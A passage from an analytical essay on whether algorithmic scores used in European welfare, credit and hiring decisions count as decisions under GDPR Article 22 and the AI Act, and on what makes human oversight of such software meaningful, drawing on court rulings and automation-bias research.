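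The court left open whether AMS's score was decisive and sent the case back. According to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025), the federal court ruled for AMS again in September 2025 because advisers kept the power to decide. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* adds that AMS had trained its advisers to judge prospects independently, that they always interviewed the jobseeker first, and that they could correct the software's value. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that by then AMS had already had to delete the data, and that the project is over.

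Premise 2 therefore depends partly on premise 3. A score is separate from the decision only if the person who receives it actually makes the decision. The second AMS judgment indicates that a well-designed procedure can persuade a court that the person does. However, compulsory use never began, so there were no years of routine records showing how often advisers would have corrected the software.

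### How strong is "strongly"?

The Court of Justice did not say what refusal rate shows that a bank draws strongly on scores. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 people with poor scores presumably does, but a bank that refuses 60 is a harder case. Even the 98 refusals are weaker evidence than they look, because people with poor scores often have low incomes and other debts, and a bank that never saw the scores might refuse many of the same people. A better test would compare applicants with similar finances but different scores, but a refused borrower has no way to make that comparison.

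Boardman and Lölfing question the Court's factual premise because agencies' contracts typically tell lenders not to rely on the score alone. But those contracts show only what lenders promised to do. When the Wiesbaden court decided OQ's case in November 2025, it went back to what TeamBank had actually done. TeamBank consulted SCHUFA for every application and used the score at several stages, but argued that income and existing debts mattered too. PPC Land reports that the court found this reliance sufficient even if other factors also influenced the result. The court required the Hesse authority to make SCHUFA explain which of OQ's data had affected her score most, though not to reveal the formula, and it allowed an appeal.

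German courts also disagree about who must prove reliance. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, written before the Wiesbaden ruling, describes the split. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed that SCHUFA's score was decisive, given its central role in the credit market, and left SCHUFA to show otherwise. The Leipzig court thought an abstract risk of decisive influence was enough. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich instead required specific proof that the score had determined the particular decision. They noted that lending rules already oblige banks to consider factors such as income and assets.

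Some first-instance judges also took the stricter view. In the judgment appealed in Nuremberg, published in the Bavarian legal database Gesetze Bayern (2025), the court held that conjecture about a score's effects was not enough. In a notice in Gesetze Bayern's *Kein Anspruch auf Erstellung eines automatisierten Scorewertes* (2025), an appeal court added that a score with no outward effect harms no one, so courts must examine reliance on the score case by case.

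An agency should not have to answer for a score that the bank ignored. But the evidence of whether the bank relied on the score is in the bank's files, so a borrower who has to prove reliance may lose because she cannot see them. Bayreuth's presumption seems closer to the purpose of Article 22, provided the agency has a fair chance to rebut it.

Austria has moved towards the stricter view. In 2019, a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score. A poor score could lead the company's system to refuse payment by invoice or instalments. A lower court held that this possibility entitled him to an explanation of the score. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) disagreed, because nobody had established that the company had made any specific decision about him. This is a reasonable reading of Article 22, but a shopper who is offered only card payment may never suspect that there was a decision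 to ask about.

It is easier to prove that a decision was automated when it was made quickly. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an energy supplier in Austria that confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. The data protection authority found that no human had taken part, and that the supplier and the credit agency KSV1870 had both made automated decisions. It accepted the supplier's decision as necessary for a contract. KSV1870's decision was unlawful because the agency had no contract with the customer and no other exception applied.

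Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) raises a more basic problem. Whether a score counts as a decision may depend on how each bank uses it, yet the credit agency must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it cannot know how its customers will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every agency score as a decision. He points to US law, which entitles consumers to see their scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever a lender later does. This approach would be less precise, but a person could ask for an explanation without first finding out how her bank used the score.

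### When the Court accepted machine matches

The Court had been more receptive to the division of labour in an earlier case about air travel. Under the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive (2016), airlines send booking data to a national police unit. Software compares the data with databases and with criteria intended to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged the system. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, June 2022), the Court upheld the directive but read strict conditions into it:

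- The unit may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert.
- People must set the criteria in advance. The unit may not use self-learning software that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention, partly because nobody might then be able to explain a match.
- The criteria must be specific and proportionate, must not discriminate directly or indirectly, and must take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt.
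- A person must review every match individually, following clear rules and objective criteria. The unit may pass a match on only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion.
- The unit must keep records of the reviews so that supervisors can check them.
- The authorities may not take a seriously adverse decision on the automated match alone, and must where necessary prefer the result of the human review.
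- Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and software work well enough to decide whether to go to court, and the court must be able to examine the evidence.

Corrêa and colleagues cite both this ruling and SCHUFA as linking human intervention to fairness, but this ruling is much more informative about what the human must do. The Court also had evidence that the reviews changed outcomes. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five of every six people the software identified were false matches. Reviewers who discard that many matches can hardly be drawing strongly on them.

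The Court accepts that a match can be separate from a decision, but it does not rely on the reviewer alone to keep the two separate. Several of its conditions apply to the measurement, before any reviewer sees a match. A welfare office that cited the ruling to defend its own arrangement would have to show that it had accepted comparable limits on its software.

### Does the AI Act reward the word "preparatory"?

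The AI Act uses a similar distinction to decide which software is high-risk. Under Article 6(3), even a system for hiring, credit or public benefits is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, or do preparatory work for an assessment. It also covers systems that detect departures from earlier decision patterns, as long as they do not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.

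Providers classify their own systems before selling them. Complying with the high-risk rules is expensive, so a company has a reason to describe its ranking tool as preparation for a human decision. The company must document its assessment. Regulators can overrule the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules, but only after they review the system.

A system in one of the listed areas is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of their lives such as work, finances, health or reliability. A credit score does this, and the Austrian court had no doubt that the AMS software did too. Calling such a score "preparatory" therefore doesn't take the system out of the high-risk category.

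The incentive remains for software that handles files without evaluating anyone. The Act's recitals give detecting duplicate applications as an example of a narrow procedural task. But if two sisters at the same address apply for a benefit and the software marks one application as a duplicate, an officer might close it unread. The recitals also give speech processing as an example of preparatory work, although transcription errors can affect how a job applicant is evaluated. A hiring system that both transcribes speech and scores applicants would be high-risk because it profiles them, but the transcription software might escape that classification if the provider sold it separately.

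The exemption also depends on the purpose for which the provider supplies the system, while the SCHUFA test depends on what the recipient does with the score. Software sold for preparatory work can come to determine decisions if an overworked office relies on it more over time.

### Choices that come before the score

All these legal tests depend on how much a score influences a later decision. But an organisation already makes decisions when it designs the measurement. It chooses what to measure, where to draw the line between categories, and which cases a person will see.

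The AMS system contained several such choices. AMS wanted to direct help to the people who would benefit most, but the software estimated each jobseeker's chances of working. Someone with poor prospects might gain much more from a training course than someone with middling prospects. The software counted gender and care duties but not motivation, debts or housing. AMS then had to choose the cut-offs between the groups, and it decided that the middle group deserved the most attention.

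An adviser could move a jobseeker to another group by correcting that person's value, but could not change what "prospects" meant or the policy of concentrating on the middle group. Even if the federal court was right that advisers decided individual cases, they did so under a definition and a policy that others had set.

People made those choices too, so humans were in charge throughout. But the claim that adding a human decision satisfies the purpose of AI rules relies on the person who decides the case, and she may not know what the designers chose or why. A jobseeker who meets her adviser has no obvious way to argue with the person who set the cut-off.

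### Moving the threshold

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 applications, 500 of them from people who do not qualify. Software gives each application a risk score between 0 and 1 and flags the 800 that score above 0.70 for refusal. An officer reviews those 800, and the office pays the other 9,200 automatically. Assume, for simplicity, that the officer always reaches the right answer. The table uses invented figures to show what might happen at three thresholds with a useful but imperfect score.

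| Threshold | Applications reviewed | Reviewed and rightly refused | Reviewed but eligible | Ineligible but paid without review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 400 | 240 | 160 | 260 |
| 0.70 | 800 | 350 | 450 | 150 |
| 0.60 | 1,400 | 420 | 980 | 80 |

If a manager raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80, 400 people are no longer reviewed. Of these, 290 qualify and get their money at once. The other 110 do not qualify, and the office pays them by mistake. If the manager lowers the threshold to 0.60, 600 more people get a review. The officer catches another 70 ineligible applications, but 530 eligible people have to wait. The same applicant, with a score of 0.65, is paid immediately if the threshold is 0.70 and waits if it is 0.60.

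The threshold also affects how carefully the officer can review each file. At 15 minutes each, 800 reviews take 200 hours. If the office lowers the threshold to 0.60 without hiring anyone, she has less than nine minutes for each one.

The officer can see from her records that 450 of the 800 flags were wrong, so she can tell her manager that the software raises too many false alarms, but she cannot identify the 150 ineligible people it failed to flag. Although she has made no mistakes, the office has missed 30 per cent of the applications it should have refused. If the provider retrains the software only on her decisions, the training data will include no examples of what the software missed.

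The office could find some of these cases by having her check a random sample of unflagged applications. A sample of 920 would contain about 15 ineligible ones, from which the office could estimate that it was missing about 150 in total. But this check would take staff time, which the office bought the software to save.

In this example the office is harmed by the cases it never sees, whereas in hiring the harm would fall on the applicants. If software picks 800 of 10,000 applications for a recruiter to read and turns down the rest, the recruiter decides which of the 800 get an interview, but the software alone has rejected 9,200 people. We would not need to ask how strongly she drew on their scores, because she never saw their applications.

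The benefits office is harder to classify under Article 22. The officer's refusals do not depend on the score, since she judges every file correctly by herself. The flag mainly determines who waits, and a short wait may not be significant enough for the article to apply. The flag might therefore count as mere measurement under the law, even though it decided who waited, which mattered to 450 eligible people.

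### Speed cameras and blood tests

Not every measurement is a decision. A laboratory measures the potassium in a patient's blood, and a doctor decides on treatment. A speed camera records a car at 80 km/h, and an official or a court decides whether to punish the driver. Few people would say that the laboratory or the camera made the decision.

This is partly because these devices measure an agreed quantity. Speed means the same thing to the driver, the police and the manufacturer, and none of them can redefine it to suit the case. A credit score is less fixed. According to the Bayreuth judgment in Gesetze Bayern (2025), SCHUFA raises or lowers a person's basic score depending on the customer's industry and the type of transaction. TeamBank had its own scorecard, which used its past experience of defaults and gave harsher predictions than the standard one for banks. OQ might have received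 a different score from another lender on the same day.

The error rate is also known or can be measured. Technicians can test a speed camera on a car travelling at a known speed, and a laboratory can test its equipment on a prepared sample. A lender can check how many of its borrowers repaid, but it cannot check whether the people it refused would have repaid. It therefore knows least about the errors that hurt applicants.

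Finally, the camera's reading and the medical test can be checked independently. Police can compare the reading with photographs of the car passing marks on the road, and a doctor who doubts a result can order another test. OQ had reason to doubt her classification, because she had kept up her mortgage payments and had no negative entries, but she had no second measurement to show that it was wrong.

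Even these measurements depend on earlier decisions. Someone set the speed limit and chose the roads for the cameras, so the cameras never record drivers on other roads. Measurement and decision remain separate because public authorities set the limit openly, drivers can look it up, and the camera's operator cannot change it for a particular car. A fraud score could come closer to this separation if the office published its threshold, checked a sample of unflagged cases and let people challenge the underlying data.

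SCHUFA has taken a step in this direction. PPC Land reports that in April 2025 it announced a score that uses 12 criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, with published points that people can add up themselves. People will be able to see which criterion lost them the most points, but they will still have to accept SCHUFA's judgement about how many points each criterion is worth.

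## What makes human oversight meaningful

The AMS case depended on premise 3, that the person who decides really exercises judgement. Even complete records of the advisers' work might not have shown whether they were doing so. An officer who accepts all 200 of a day's recommendations may have checked each one and found that the software was right. Overrides don't prove judgement either, since an officer may override 20 at random to look diligent.

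The two officers differ in what they would have done if the cases had been different. If one applicant had lost her job last week and the software had missed it, the careful officer would have noticed and decided otherwise. So premise 3 has to mean roughly that the facts and reasons that ought to matter can change the person's decision even when the software's output stays the same. This requires meaningful human involvement, by someone who has the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result, and who uses them.

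### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many states and scholars agreed that humans should keep control over lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of what that control involved. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person might influence only the less important parts of a process, or know so little that she just pushes a button when a light comes on.

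Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build their theory on work about moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can prevent someone from responding to reasons, as when they see a strong reason to go outside but are unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to whole systems of people and machines, and derive two necessary conditions for control.

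The tracking condition is that a system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. This means the system would have behaved differently if those reasons or the relevant facts had been different. A high success rate does not show that a system meets this condition. In one of their examples, software can tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. A fraud model could have the same defect if it relied on postcodes, since an honest applicant from a postcode associated with fraud would get a high fraud score whatever her circumstances.

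The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody satisfies the condition. The same could easily happen with a software vendor and a benefits officer.

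However, the person who signs the decision need not meet these conditions. The relevant reasons may be those of legislators or designers, and the person who understands the system may be anyone along the chain. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the theory to scientific research, also requires only that some of the people involved meet the conditions. An office might therefore have meaningful human control because of one expert manager, even if its officers approved everything without reading it. Tracking and tracing are useful for assessing a whole arrangement, but premise 3 could still be false in an office that satisfied both.

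Control also does not guarantee good decisions. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of the weapon, and an office that deliberately uses harsh software to deter claims is also in control of that software.

Some of the relevant reasons are hard to see in any single case. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes proximal reasons, which bear on one action, from distal reasons, such as long-term plans, values and the commitments of a role. In the paper's example, an AI secretary declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal makes sense because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals go to them, and the head's commitment to mentoring suffers. A benefits officer who sees one file at a time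 could likewise approve a hundred defensible refusals without noticing that most went to people with irregular incomes.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the individual. They assume that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

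- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button or an override that nobody acts on is only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what might go wrong and what would happen if she intervened.
- Self-control: she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. She may lose this ability if she is severely short of sleep, or if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
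- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks and gives proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who overrides admissions software to reject highly ranked applicants of colour may meet the other conditions, but he fails this one.

According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. So an office cannot fairly blame an officer for an error she had no means of detecting, even if her name is on the letter. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This suggests that people in such a position may also feel less responsible, though they can be wrong about how much they contributed.

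One decision about how to organise the work can weaken several of the conditions. If an office cuts the time per case, the officer learns less about each applicant and may not have time to enter an override. If it demands a report after every override, she may take more care, or she may let a doubtful output stand because she cannot explain her doubts. Conflicting roles can also affect her intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to invite only the best candidates and guard against unfair rankings. If he can correct an unfair ranking only by interviewing people who look less suitable on paper, he has a reason not to correct it.

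Good intentions are the hardest of these to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop someone who means harm, but suggests that satisfying and motivating work makes good intentions more likely.

### In the loop but overseeing nothing

A person is in the loop if every output requires her involvement, and on the loop if the process runs without her and she can only correct it. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone on the loop who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene, so that she substantially reduces the risks from the AI. Under this definition, someone who must approve every case is not a human overseer, because she is in the loop.

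Suppose a benefits officer must click "approve" before any of the software's decisions can take effect, and she approves whatever appears. She is in the loop for every case, but the outcomes would be the same if a device pressed the button automatically. She isn't overseeing the decisions, because she has no influence on what they are.

In a second hypothetical office, the software's decisions take effect after a day unless someone stops them. A trained supervisor compares refusal rates across groups, reads a sample of files, and can hold back a decision or suspend the software. On most days she changes nothing. Baum and Laux point out that her watching still has value, because a competent overseer would have stopped a defective decision. Ordinary decisions can take effect without her, but she may protect applicants much better than the officer who clicks.

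For this reason Baum and Laux think that effective monitoring, which the AI Act requires, can protect people better than the human presence that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require. But the claim is about arrangements in which a person decides, so good monitoring does not make it true. In the second office nobody adjudicates the files that the supervisor leaves unopened, so a person may never consider an applicant's unusual circumstances. And if the supervisor only read weekly logs of decisions already in effect, she could not prevent that week's wrongful refusals, only improve later decisions.

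An office can ask one person both to decide cases and to oversee the software. Baum and Laux accept this where nobody else is available, but warn that someone who runs a process may lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. They recommend adding independent oversight at another level of the organisation and designing systems to show when the person's judgement differs from independent benchmarks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives a medical example of oversight at several levels. Front-line radiologists use software to look for bleeding in head scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and safety officers watch for changes in the software's performance.

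### Judging independently or through the machine

Two people in the same causal role can still think in very different ways. Baum and Laux therefore add a second dimension: whether the person forms her judgement independently of the machine or through it. They call the independent kind complementary and the dependent kind hybrid. Their test is whether she could in principle have formed the same judgement by other means.

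A judge who sees a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending can also weigh the facts and the law, and could reach the same conclusion without the score. A surgeon who relies on an augmented-reality display to see structures hidden beneath the tissue could not make the same judgement without it.

Human oversight can gradually become less meaningful as a person works with a system. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who works with an early-warning system for so long that its models change her sense of which patients are in danger. Even when she overrides an alert, she may still be assessing patients the way the system does.

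The surgeon's dependence is useful to her, but the same kind of dependence is a defect in someone whose job is to check the machine. Suppose software gets 10 of every 100 applications wrong. An officer who works from the files alone and catches eight of these errors will leave two, ignoring any new errors she introduces. An officer who derives her view from the score will leave all ten, because her view is wrong whenever the score is wrong. The first officer's agreement with the software is evidence that it is right, but the second officer's is not, because she would have agreed either way.

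A person who sees a score can still judge a case independently, but when they see it can matter. Sterz and colleagues note that a high score can make a person pay more attention to facts that fit it. As possible remedies, they mention requiring people to think about the case for some time before deciding, or showing them the output only after they have formed a view. DWP's arrangement goes further, since its employee never sees the score.

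### Four minutes and no file

An adjudicator at a benefits office might see each applicant's name, a risk score and a recommendation to pay or refuse. No decision takes effect without her, and she has the authority to override any recommendation. But she has only four minutes per case and cannot open the underlying file.

| Requirement | Does she or the office meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Only as far as the software does | She cannot respond to a reason that the software missed |
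| Tracing | Not through her | She knows people will hold her responsible, but not where the software tends to fail |
| Causal power | Yes | Her override changes the outcome |
| Epistemic access | No | She has no facts to compare with the recommendation |
| Self-control | Probably | She can choose freely, but her attention may fade over 105 cases in a seven-hour day |
| Fitting intentions | Unknown | They depend on her and on the targets the office sets |
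| Necessary for the output | Yes | The office cannot pay or refuse anyone without her |
| In a position to oversee | No | She cannot recognise the cases that need intervention |
| Independent judgement | No | Everything she knows about an applicant's eligibility comes from the software |

Suppose an applicant's income looks high because an insurer paid her after a house fire. The file records the reason for the payment, but the software counts it as earnings and recommends refusal. The adjudicator would see the same screen if the money had been wages. The vendor's engineers may know that the model mishandles one-off payments but assume the adjudicator will catch the errors. Nobody satisfies the tracing condition unless a manager understands this weakness and accepts responsibility for its effects.

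Even if the adjudicator has good intentions, they cannot make up for the missing file, because all four of the conditions in Sterz and colleagues are necessary. Her authority to override the software doesn't help much either, because without the file she would only be guessing, and might refuse people whom the software had rightly recommended for payment.

Training the adjudicator to understand the score would not solve the problem, because she could know exactly what a score of 0.7 meant and still have no way of finding out about the fire. Sterz and colleagues observe that the AI Act's list of what overseers must be able to do includes interpreting a system's output but does not mention its input, which can matter just as much.

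If the office gave her the file but kept the four-minute limit, she could probably check a short form and two payslips, but she could not check a year of bank statements from a self-employed applicant. Premise 3 would then be true of only some of her cases. With half an hour and the full file, she could judge most applicants on their merits. If she still knew nothing about the model's general weaknesses, she would be a good adjudicator, but someone else would have to oversee the software.

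### Are the conditions too demanding?

Ordinary human decisions may also fail these tests. A loan officer without software may be tired, hurried or prejudiced, and may rely on a colleague's summary instead of reading the documents. It would be odd to hold an officer who uses software to a higher standard than officers were held to before.

None of these accounts requires perfection. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and accept that an overseer can be unsure or even ignorant about some things as long as she knows enough for her task. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise allow a reasonable threshold that depends on the setting. For example, they would expect a care robot to respond better to a user's distress than a shop robot would.

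The adjudicator does not have to know everything herself either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and that one of them may be responsible for an accident. Organisations can also make the task easier. A city could build separate lanes so that automated cars never meet cyclists, and a benefits office could use its software only for simple applications and give the irregular ones to staff from the start.

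The objection does suggest a sensible benchmark, which is how well the same officer would have judged the case without the software. The adjudicator with no file falls below it because her predecessor could at least read the application. But if officers see everything they used to see, along with a score, the usual human failings alone do not make premise 3 false.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) raises the more serious objection that, according to most of the research, people cannot reliably perform any of the functions that oversight policies expect of them. It argues that governments should rely on institutional oversight instead. If this is right, offices will rarely meet the conditions however well they organise the work. That would be a reason to doubt premise 3, but not to relax the conditions, since a lower standard would not help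 anyone catch more errors.

### Is "meaningful" too vague to enforce?

None of these accounts gives a number that an office could use to decide whether four minutes is enough. They rely on terms such as "sufficient" knowledge, "fitting" intentions and "relevant" reasons. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness as intentional, because different settings need different levels of knowledge and power, but they also list it as a limitation of their account. They do not try to say how much effectiveness is enough.

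Sterz and colleagues treat "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as synonyms, but the EDPS distinguishes them. It calls oversight meaningful when active involvement improves the quality of decisions and is not just a formality, and effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Under this definition of "meaningful", an officer who studied every file but never improved on the decisions of very good software would not be meaningfully involved. It seems better to count her as exercising judgement, as premise 3 requires, and to consider what her judgement achieves separately, under premise 4.

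*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the framework about which reasons count under the tracking condition. As Baum and colleagues explain his view, a system should respond to considerations that really count for or against an action, not just to whatever motivates the people in charge. But some moral theories hold that such reasons are the same for everyone. If so, a system could respond to them perfectly without that showing who controlled it or who was responsible.

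Baum and colleagues answer that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. A supervisor has reasons to make time for her own students that a stranger does not have. Similarly, a benefits officer has a special reason to consider an applicant's hardship. Roles help identify whose reasons matter, but roles within an office can conflict, for instance when the officer's manager has a reason to clear the backlog. The concept of tracking does not determine which reason takes priority, though the law on benefits may.

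However, a standard can be unclear in borderline cases and still be clear enough to enforce in many others. Courts apply standards such as "reasonable care" without a complete list of careless acts. Similarly, an adjudicator without the file clearly has too little information, even if nobody knows the minimum number of minutes a review requires. The EDPS adds practical advice to the four conditions, such as giving reviewers appropriate time and ensuring that they can override the system without fear of consequences. A regulator cannot observe intentions directly, but it can read the office's targets and ask what happened to staff who disagreed with the software.

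Researchers have also begun to measure control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator study in which drivers of a partially automated car faced dangerous situations while overtaking. The study combined measures of the drivers' behaviour and of their sense of control. Using both makes sense because a driver, like an adjudicator, may feel in control without being so. But a regulator could not learn from such measurements how much control is enough.

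Vagueness therefore causes the most trouble in borderline cases. Two regulators could reasonably disagree about an officer who has the full file and eight minutes to read it. A fixed minimum of ten minutes would settle that disagreement, but an officer could comply by leaving the file open without reading it.

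## Why reviewers tend to approve what the machine says

Laziness may explain why an officer leaves a file open without reading it, but people who are trying to do the job well also approve wrong outputs, sometimes with contrary evidence on the same screen. Much of the research on this began in aviation, where computers had started to monitor the instruments for pilots.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that told them what to do. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students took part, half of them with the computer. All of them used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. There were 100 of these events in a little over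 an hour. The computer failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned the students that it could make both kinds of mistake, and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Those with the computer also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them. Automation bias covers both errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem, and errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong instruction.

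These students relied too much on the computer even though they thought it missed more events than it did. On average, they guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. This suggests that point (b) of the AI Act's Article 14 may not be enough, because it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias.

The computer helped overall. Skitka's figures show that students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events with it and about 84 without it, because its help on the 88 events it got right outweighed the harm on the other 12. The abstract of the 1999 article reports that students without the computer did better at monitoring, but this seems to refer to the events on which it failed. An airline might reasonably accept that trade, but it would be a poor result for anyone who had put the students there to catch the computer's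 mistakes.

### When deferring is reasonable

A reviewer who nearly always agrees with good software may be doing exactly what she should. Suppose software handles 1,000 benefit applications and gets 950 right. In 30 of the 50 wrong cases, the file contains a visible discrepancy, such as a payslip that doesn't match the income the software used. The same kind of discrepancy turns up harmlessly in 19 of the 950 correct cases. (The figures are invented.)

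When the officer sees no discrepancy, the software is wrong in 20 of 951 files, or about 2 per cent. When she sees one, it is wrong in 30 of 49, or about 61 per cent. She should therefore usually accept the output, but investigate those 49 files. Reasonable reliance means trusting the software less when she sees a discrepancy, while biased deference means approving those 49 files as readily as the others. An officer who investigated all 49 and correctly overturned 30 outputs would still approve the output in 97 per cent of all 1,000 files.

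By this test Skitka's students were biased, because they had gauges that were always right. The participants in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) are harder to fault. In that experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions that they could discuss with GPT-4, a language model from 2023 that was right 75 per cent of the time on these questions. They knew it was usually but not always correct. Someone who knew nothing about the subject and could not spot a bad answer could do no better than accept everything and score 75 per cent.

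Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study with more hopeful results, in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that some of the benefit came from people answering when they knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer. People can beat the model this way without being able to tell when it is wrong, and their advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

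Deferring to the output is sensible and may be efficient. But an officer who cannot evaluate the output is not exercising the judgement on the case that premise 3 requires, even if she has good reasons to defer.

### The causes of biased deference

Aviation Today (2000) reports several explanations that Skitka and her colleagues proposed for their results. People tend to choose the path of least mental effort. They work less hard when they share a task, just as they clap less loudly in a group, and they feel less responsible for the outcome. They may also treat the computer as an authority that knows more than they do. The students' errors fit all these explanations, so the results don't show which one mattered most.

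The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise mentions that people may wrongly approve an output because they overlook the signs of an error, or because they notice them but believe the machine is more likely to be right. An office would need a different remedy for each. Putting the payslip next to the score might help an officer who would otherwise never open it, but would do little for one who reads the payslip and assumes the software has a better source.

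A reviewer has few reasons to stay alert when the software is rarely wrong. If checking a file takes five minutes and the software is wrong in one case out of five, a perfect reviewer finds an error every 25 minutes. If it is wrong in one case out of 50, she finds one about every four hours, and nearly all her checks end in agreement. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* claims that the capacity for oversight "decays precisely when the system is good". The paper assumes this in a theoretical model, and Skitka's experiment did not test it because the computer's reliability never varied. Recchia and colleagues cite related evidence from Khan and others, who had language models argue for an answer that was wrong half the time. People judging the answers agreed more often with the stronger models, and so made more mistakes.

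Checking can also be dull. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops on exam grading in which participants had 20 minutes to check the marks for two exercises with 41 answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline answers or on the AI's known weaknesses, but a reviewer can concentrate on the weaknesses only if someone has told her what they are.

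People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. Suppose an officer reading a file by herself would put the risk of fraud at 30 per cent. If the screen first shows her a score of 80, she might read the same file and lower the estimate only to 55. If her office refuses applications above 50, she will refuse this one. Her estimate is 25 points below the software's but leads to the same refusal, and she may sincerely believe that she judged the case independently.

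*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants anchored on a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. This is worse than simple deference to a good tool, which would at least improve accuracy.

Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes reviewers defer more to AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology assessments, AI advice generally improved performance, but in about 7 per cent of cases participants accepted wrong advice and made an error they would probably not have made alone. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, perhaps because there were too few of them to show a difference. But under pressure participants' judgements moved closer to the AI's wrong outputs, so the errors may have been more serious. According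 to a review that Recchia and colleagues cite, a heavier mental load worsens automation bias, though the bias also occurs when people have only one task.

Reviewers can risk more by overriding the software than by approving its output. If an officer approves a wrong refusal, she can blame the software, and the applicant may never appeal. If she overrides the software and pays a fraudster, she alone is responsible for the mistake. The International AI Safety Report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Having to justify an override in writing could have the same effect as the extra effort, though the experiment does not show how much fear of blame would add.

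### When professionals got fair and discriminatory advice

People can also rely on a machine too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews some of the research on automation, notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using a tool. An officer who finds that 450 of 800 fraud flags were wrong might well start to ignore later ones. A large experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) found that professionals made both kinds of mistake.

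For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. In a simulated job, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In a simulated loan, they received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and then decided how much to give back.

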